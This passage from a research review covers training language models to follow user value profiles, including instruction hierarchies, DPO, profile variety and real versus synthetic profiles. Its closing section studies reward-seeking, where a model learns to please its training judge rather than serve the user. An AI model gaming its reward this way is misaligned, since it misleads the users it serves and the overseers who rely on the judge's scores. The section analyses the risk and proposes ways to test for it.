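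A more informative comparison added instructions that the model should override, while keeping the number of demands it had to satisfy the same. Accuracy fell by 7 to 24 points, depending on the model, as the number of conflicts rose from zero to as many as 11. Reasoning helped some models a great deal. For example, GPT-5.4's accuracy on coding tasks rose from 15.5% without reasoning to 60.9% with a lot of it.

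The way a ranking is written also affects how well models follow it. Zhang and colleagues replaced ranks, where 1 is the highest priority, with scores, where a larger number means higher priority. On coding tasks, this lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 8.4 points and raised Qwen3.5 122B's by 5.9, although the order of priorities had not changed. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system-level instructions, mentions evidence that models sometimes follow lower-priority instructions more reliably than higher-priority ones.

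Few value profiles would need a dozen numbered levels. The shampoo buyer ranks two concerns in plain words, so the results for a single decision are more relevant. But even those results come from tasks where it is obvious which instruction an answer obeyed, and it is often not obvious which value an answer followed.

### Training on resolved conflicts

Models can also learn from examples in which someone has resolved the conflict. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) reports that training on such examples made a model much more robust than stating the order of priority in a system message did.

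*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026) applies this idea to five levels. From highest to lowest priority, these are the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, a configuration for each user, the user's message, and text from tools or documents. The user configuration is the closest to a value profile. Bolliger and Jäger trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 8,700 pairs of answers. In most pairs, the preferred answer follows the higher of two conflicting levels and the rejected answer follows the lower one.

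Their version of DPO requires a wider margin for more serious violations. With the levels numbered from 0 (highest) to 4, the margin for a conflict between a higher level *i* and a lower level *j* is

$$\delta(i,j) = 0.3 \times (j - i) \times (4 - i)$$

Training subtracts this margin inside the logistic function σ of the DPO loss, so the model has to prefer the right answer more strongly before the loss becomes small. The margin is 0.3 × 4 × 4 = 4.8 when text from a tool overrides a platform rule, and 0.3 × 1 × 3 = 0.9 when a user configuration overrides the developer's prompt.

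Training raised the share of new conflicts that the model resolved correctly from 24.5% to 83.8%. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs reached 81.4%, so most of the gain came from the examples, not the margin. But the starting figure is misleadingly low because the prompts marked each level with symbols new to the untrained model, and about half of its answers were empty. When Bolliger and Jäger presented the same conflicts as plain text, the untrained model resolved 66.0% correctly and the trained model 79.3%. This 13-point gain is a fairer estimate of the benefit, though it may be too low because training always used the symbols.

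The test conflicts were new, but the order of the levels was the same as in training. The model could therefore rely on the order it had learned, whereas a model that follows value profiles has to use each user's ranking. Bolliger and Jäger also trained a version with the top three levels merged, so it learned no order among them. Without that order, it resolved only 51.1% of conflicts between the developer's prompt and a user configuration. It did better when one side was a platform rule, apparently because those rules are recognizable from their style. This fits the account in which models learn associations with particular kinds of text.

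Poole and Jahanbakhsh's adapters were also trained on resolved conflicts. In each training pair, the scenario has opposed values and the preferred answer expresses the adapter's value. On new scenarios, LoRA-DPO raised Llama's alignment from 0.131 to 0.377 without any mention of the person's values in the prompt. However, the training scenarios covered every pair of values used to build the test scenarios. Each adapter also favours the same value every time, and the selection formula applies the person's ranking by determining which adapters are used.

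Neither study trained a model to read a ranking from the profile and apply it. To do that, a researcher could pair each scenario with a profile that ranks two values, and reverse both the ranking and the preferred answer in half of the examples. The researcher could then test the model on pairs of values that had never conflicted in training.

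## What more data and more varied profiles buy

Papers often use "scale" to describe all the different ways a training set for value profiles can grow. The number of training examples, which is 196,956 for Janus, is one of six quantities that could affect how well a model handles new profiles.

| Quantity | What it counts | Janus |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Triples of profile, request and answer | 196,956 |
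| Distinct requests | Different questions or tasks | 65,653 |
| Distinct profiles | Different profile texts | 196,956 |
| Distinct values | Different descriptions of a demand | 797,904 |
| Profiles per request | Profiles paired with the same request | 3 |
| Size of the base model | Parameters, the numbers that training adjusts | 7 billion |

More requests expose the model to more subjects, such as tenancy agreements as well as shampoo, and more profiles and values give it practice with more kinds of demands. Pairing the same request with several profiles trains the model to use the profile, because the request alone doesn't determine the right response. A larger base model may interpret descriptions better even before profile training.

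### Tripling Janus's messages

Lee and colleagues trained versions of Janus with one, two and three system messages per request. The table gives the plain average of the scores on the five benchmarks that supplied the test requests. (Janus's overall score of 4.17 is slightly lower because it weights all 921 items equally.)

| Messages per request | Training examples | Average score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
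| 1 | 66,000 | 4.18 |
| 2 | 132,000 | 4.19 |
| 3 | 197,000 | 4.20 |

The last score comes from the Janus row in the paper's main results. The corresponding row in the data-size comparison has different numbers, probably because of a copying error. Its first three numbers repeat those in the 132,000-example row, shifted by one column, and its last two equal the overall averages of Janus and its DPO version.

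Tripling the training data raised the average score by less than 0.03 and slightly lowered the score on one of the five benchmarks, although Lee and colleagues call the scaling effect evident. Using some of the added data for DPO helped more. When the average is weighted by item, the model trained on one message per request scored 4.14. Training it to imitate the other two thirds of the data as well raised the score to 4.17, while using some of that data as rejected answers in DPO raised it to 4.24.

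Variety may still matter despite the small rise. Even the smallest training set had about 66,000 different messages, so we can learn little from this comparison about the effect of going from ten profiles to a thousand. The model with the next least variety was trained with a single stock message and scored 3.87. It also learned from generally helpful answers instead of tailored ones, so we can't attribute the difference to the messages alone.

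The test also leaves little room for improvement. GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote the training answers, averages 4.41 across the five benchmarks, only 0.23 above the model with the least data. Janus also scores almost as well when the message is hidden, so the test could easily miss an improvement in how closely a model follows profiles. For the same reason, the good result with one message per request doesn't show that one message is enough.

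### A better base model

With the full training set, changing the base model from Mistral 7B to Llama 3 8B raised the average from 4.20 to 4.34, about five times the gain from tripling the data. Model size also mattered, since Llama 2 averaged 4.19 with 7 billion parameters and 4.32 with 13 billion.

Most of this advantage probably comes from better writing in general. The developers' instruction-tuned versions, which were not trained on these profiles, averaged 4.00 for Mistral 7B and 4.17 for Llama 3 8B. The profile-trained models scored higher than these versions by similar amounts, 0.20 for Mistral and 0.17 for Llama, so the newer base model raised the scores without making profile training noticeably more effective.

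Model size may matter more for values absent from training. In Yang and colleagues' tests, only the largest of three editing models handled a new request for conciseness well.

### Separating variety from volume

The quantities in a training set constrain one another. If there are *N* examples, *K* distinct profiles with *m* examples each, and *R* distinct requests with *r* profiles each, then

$$N = K \times m = R \times r$$

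Every message in Janus's training set is unique, so *m* is 1 and *K* equals *N*. Because adding examples always adds profiles, this kind of comparison can't show which of the two helped.

To isolate the effect of variety, a researcher could train several models that differ only in the number of distinct profiles in their training data. Each model would train on 60,000 examples, made from 20,000 requests with three profiles per request. The first would see 60 profiles, each used 1,000 times, and the others would see 600 profiles each used 100 times, 6,000 each used 10 times, and 60,000 each used once. The base model, the number of training steps and the pool of values would stay the same.

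All four models would then answer the same requests with the same new profiles. If scores kept rising up to 60,000 profiles, more variety would be worth paying for. If they levelled off at 600, the money would be better spent on more requests or better answers. Because the total is fixed, the models with fewer profiles would train on more examples of each, so they might well do better on familiar profiles.

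A second series would hold the number of profiles at 6,000 and vary how many values they draw on. Recombining 20 values can produce thousands of profiles, but a model trained on them might still handle a clause about small farmers poorly.

Existing training sets vary widely in how often they reuse a profile. The table includes the set built from Bluesky posts in *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*.

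| Training set | Distinct profiles | Examples | Examples per profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus | 197,000 | 197,000 | 1 |
| Bluesky profiles | 826 | 90,000 | About 110 |
| Safety configurations (Zhang and colleagues) | At most 320 | 122,000 pairs | At least 380 |
| Principles for a reward model (Yu and colleagues) | 150 | About 4,000 | About 27 |

These sets can't be plotted on one curve because their tasks and scores differ. But training on 150 principles raised accuracy on new ones by 10.6 points, and most of the gain from the safety configurations carried over to new categories. A few hundred profiles can therefore be useful when the demands are limited in kind, such as permissions or style rules. Ordinary users' values vary much more and may require more profiles.

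### Changing the profiles but not the number of examples

Some of the best evidence on variety comes from testing how well models predict people's survey answers. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen et al., 2024) converts the World Values Survey into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". The data cover about 93,000 people and 253 questions. A model reads up to 200 of one person's statements and predicts which statement that person chose on another question.

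The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on this task and tested it on 800 new people. The survey questions were the same in training and testing, so the profiles were new but of a familiar kind. In one comparison, they gave each model 800 training examples per question and varied whether the profiles contained value statements, demographic facts such as age, or an equal mixture of both.

| Profiles in training | Accuracy with value statements | Accuracy with demographic facts |
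|---|---|---|
| Value statements only | 73.5% | 62.8% |
| Demographic facts only | 63.8% | 67.4% |
| Half of each | 73.7% | 68.0% |

The mixture did at least as well as each specialized set on that set's own type of profile. Replacing half of the value profiles with demographic ones did not lower scores on value profiles and raised scores on demographic profiles by about 5 points. Because the mixture included both types, this result shows the benefit of covering more types in training, not generalization to an unseen type.

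The specialized models showed little transfer between profile types. Training on demographic facts raised accuracy with value statements from 54.3% to 63.8%, still below the 65.0% that always choosing the most common answer would score. The model may have learned only which answers are popular, which would help with any profile.

Profile length matters too. Jiang and colleagues varied the number of statements in each profile while keeping 800 examples per question. Accuracy, now averaged over coarse and detailed answer options, was 66.1% when every profile had 200 statements and 66.5% when lengths varied randomly from 50 to 200. Combining the two sets, still at 800 examples per question, raised accuracy to 67.3%.

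Doubling the combined set to 1,600 examples per question added only 0.4 points on this test, less than mixing profile lengths did. The exact amounts of data are slightly uncertain because the paper's limitations section gives a maximum of 200 people per question, which doesn't match the figures in its results.

Detailed answers were also more useful in training than coarse ones. The detailed options distinguish degrees, such as feeling "very secure" and "quite secure", while the coarse ones merge them. On coarse options, a model trained on detailed ones scored 73.3%, almost the same as the 73.6% scored by a model trained on coarse ones. On detailed options, the coarse-trained model scored only 44.1%, compared with 59.9% for the detail-trained model. A model trained mostly on profiles that record only approval of animal welfare might similarly do poorly with a user who says how much extra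 they would pay for it.

For comparison, a simple lookup method finds the people in the survey whose statements best match the new person's and takes a majority vote among them. Its accuracy was 62.4% with 1,600 people to search and 66.6% with about 92,000. The best trained model reached 67.7% with 1,600 people per question, though it may have seen many more than 1,600 in total because the sample could differ from question to question. Even so, it is hard to explain the model's result as a search for the most similar profile, because that search was slightly less accurate even with access to everyone.

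### Transfer between regions and topics

Jiang and colleagues also trained a separate model on data from each of six continents. Most models did best or second best on people from their own continent, but some transferred well to others. The North American model was the most accurate of the six for South America, and the European model was the most accurate for Africa.

The model for Oceania did badly almost everywhere else. All of its training data came from New Zealand, and Jiang and colleagues suspected that the answers were too uniform. They measured this with Shannon's evenness index,

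$$J' = \frac{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}{\ln S}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of people choosing option *i* and *S* is the number of options. With two options, an even split gives 1, a 90–10 split gives about 0.47, and complete agreement gives 0. Oceania did have a lower index than the other continents. Developers could apply the same measure to value profiles. A set in which 90% of users put animals before cost gives the model little practice with the opposite ranking, however many profiles it contains.

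A model trained on people from all regions matched or beat the continental models everywhere. This suggests that variety helps, unless the global model also had more data.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) reports transfer between topics. Jo trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to match the distribution of Americans' answers to opinion surveys. The model's average distance from the human distributions fell from 0.22 to 0.12 on training questions and to 0.13 on new ones, so almost all of the improvement carried over.

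Jo then trained the model on one of eight topics at a time, which brought its answers on other topics closer to the human ones in almost every case. Answers improved most on topics related to the training topic, such as trust in institutions after training on politics. A training set might therefore need only a few well-chosen topics, since training on each would also improve answers on related ones.

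But much of this transfer may come from models learning to spread probability more evenly across answers. Language models often put too much probability on one answer, and training on any topic could correct this. Jo found that one global adjustment of this kind, without changing which answers the model favoured, reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.17, more than half of the improvement from training. The cross-topic results compare each trained model with the unadjusted original, so they don't show how much the model learned about opinions on the new topics. The model also had to match a single national distribution rather than follow a profile.

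### Profiles from real posts and invented ones

The Bluesky study tests whether profiles based on real people are better for training than invented ones. For each of 826 users, a language model extracted traits from up to 100 posts, removed duplicates and contradictions, and summarized the rest in a short biography. For comparison, a language model invented profiles from a few examples.

The invented profiles were much less varied than those of the Bluesky users. Entropy measures how mixed a population is, and is zero when everyone is the same. For country of birth, it was 0.92 among the invented users, 3.61 among the Bluesky users, and 4.33 in PRISM, a dataset with survey data from real people.

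With 90,000 training examples from each source, models trained on the Bluesky profiles did better in 13 of 15 comparisons on films, books and news. Their answers to open-ended questions also scored higher for all five base models. For Qwen3, the advantage on a ten-point scale was 0.55 with 8 billion parameters, 0.38 with 14 billion and 0.17 with 32 billion. Larger models may depend less on the source of the profiles, although the researchers also trained the largest one with a lighter method.

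Better synthetic profiles almost eliminated the advantage. DeepPersona and Nemotron-Personas are more elaborate sources of synthetic profiles, and Nemotron's designers aimed to match real-world distributions. The next table gives F1 scores for predicting which films users would like.

| Source of training profiles | Olmo 3 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| No profile training | 0.012 | 0.388 |
| Simple invented profiles | 0.295 | 0.408 |
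| DeepPersona | 0.377 | 0.434 |
| Nemotron-Personas | 0.428 | 0.452 |
| Unedited Bluesky posts | 0.427 | 0.430 |
| Bluesky profiles | 0.437 | 0.456 |

Nemotron's profiles closed more than 90% of the gap between simple invented profiles and Bluesky ones in both models. This suggests that real people's profiles help mainly because they are varied and representative, and that a good synthetic set can have the same qualities. The evidence covers one task and two fairly small models. Olmo's gains were large partly because it answered "No" to almost everything before training.

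Varied profiles are useful only if they change the training answers. In a test on PRISM, the researchers reduced real and invented profiles to categories such as age and birthplace, then had a language model predict which answers each user would prefer. It gave 87.2% of the training pairs the same label whether the profile was real or invented. With most labels the same, models trained on the two sets had similar scores.

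More profiles of the same kind also wouldn't correct two mismatches between the training data and the music test data. In the test data, 56.4% of the items that people liked were by an artist already in their listening history, compared with 24.2% in the training data made from Bluesky profiles and none in the data made from invented ones. Likes and dislikes were equally common in the training data, but 90% of the test items were dislikes. Training on either kind of data made music predictions worse for every model tested.

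Greater overall similarity to real data didn't reliably come with better predictions either. The researchers measured similarity with MAUVE, which scores how alike two collections of text are on a scale from 0 to 1. Using Bluesky profiles raised the score for news data from 0.013 to 0.090, by far the largest increase, but predictions about news hardly improved for most models. For books, the score rose only from 0.007 to 0.011, while predictions improved greatly.

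Training on more varied profiles can also make a model worse at other tasks. Qwen3 8B's score on a school mathematics test fell from 87.6% to 86.4% after training with invented profiles, and to 82.3% after training with Bluesky profiles. The paper attributes the larger drop to stronger specialization.

### Learning to please the judge

If a single model judges every training answer, more varied profiles could teach the student to write answers that the judge scores highly instead of answers that suit the user. This objection applies most directly to reinforcement learning, where the judge scores the student's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

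*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines how a trait can spread under such training even though the reward doesn't depend on it. In the paper's toy example, actions are rewarded only for their quality, but a second trait is correlated with quality. The trait becomes more common if the correlation is positive and less common if it is negative. If no available action shows the trait, its frequency can't change.

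The paper uses the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form,

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}$$

Here *z* is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, *w* is the relative weight the training update gives that answer, and bars denote averages. Suppose half of a model's answers mention an animal-testing certificate, and an update gives the answers that mention it a weight of 1.2 and the others a weight of 1. The covariance is 0.05 and the average weight is 1.1, so the share that mentions a certificate rises by about 4.5 points, to 54.5%.

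Varied profiles can stop some traits from spreading in this way. Short answers get more reward under "Be brief" and less under "Explain things fully", so the effects on the model's usual length roughly cancel. But if the judge gives higher scores to answers with a friendly closing sentence under every profile, adding profiles won't stop that trait from spreading, even to users who don't want it.

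A judge's influence may also be hard to see in its scores. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes traits passing from a judge to a student through scores alone. In one setup, the judge's trait concerned sloths and lemurs, while the student's task involved numbers. Averaging the reward over tokens instead of summing it reduced the transfer from 0.089 to 0.033 on the paper's measure, but six of eight pairs of runs still moved in the judge's direction.

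A stronger version of the objection is that the student may learn to reason about what the judge will reward. *Physics of RL* proposes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes this reward-seeking more likely. In its toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough. For each tenfold drop in its starting probability, the task diversity needed for it to dominate grows by a roughly constant factor.

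The argument is plausible for value profiles, because "work out what the judge will like" is useful with every profile and "write two sentences" with only some. But "do what the description says" is also useful with every profile, so variety favours both general strategies over narrow habits. The two strategies earn different rewards only when the judge misreads the profile or has biases of its own, so how often that happens may matter more than the number of profiles.

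Evidence from real models is still limited. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It could be used to test such arguments quantitatively, but it concerns reinforcement learning in general, not value profiles. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI on whether models come to favour their grader's wishes during reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model.

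Most of the models trained on value profiles, including Janus and the Bluesky models, used supervised fine-tuning or DPO on fixed data. No judge scored their outputs during training, so predictions about reward-seeking don't apply to them directly. They can still pick up one model's preferences if that model wrote the answers or ranked the pairs in their training data.

In the Bluesky study, GPT-OSS-120B both generated the training data and judged the open-ended answers. When the researchers rescored the answers with a judge from another model family, the scores shifted by a steady one point or so, but the models ranked in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.945). The gains therefore weren't specific to one judge, though the two judges may share some biases.

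The experiment with 60 to 60,000 profiles could test the objection directly if the researcher trained the models by reinforcement learning with one judge and also had people score the answers. Both sets of scores should rise if more profiles teach the models to follow descriptions, but the judge's scores would rise faster than the human scores if the models learn to produce what the judge rewards.
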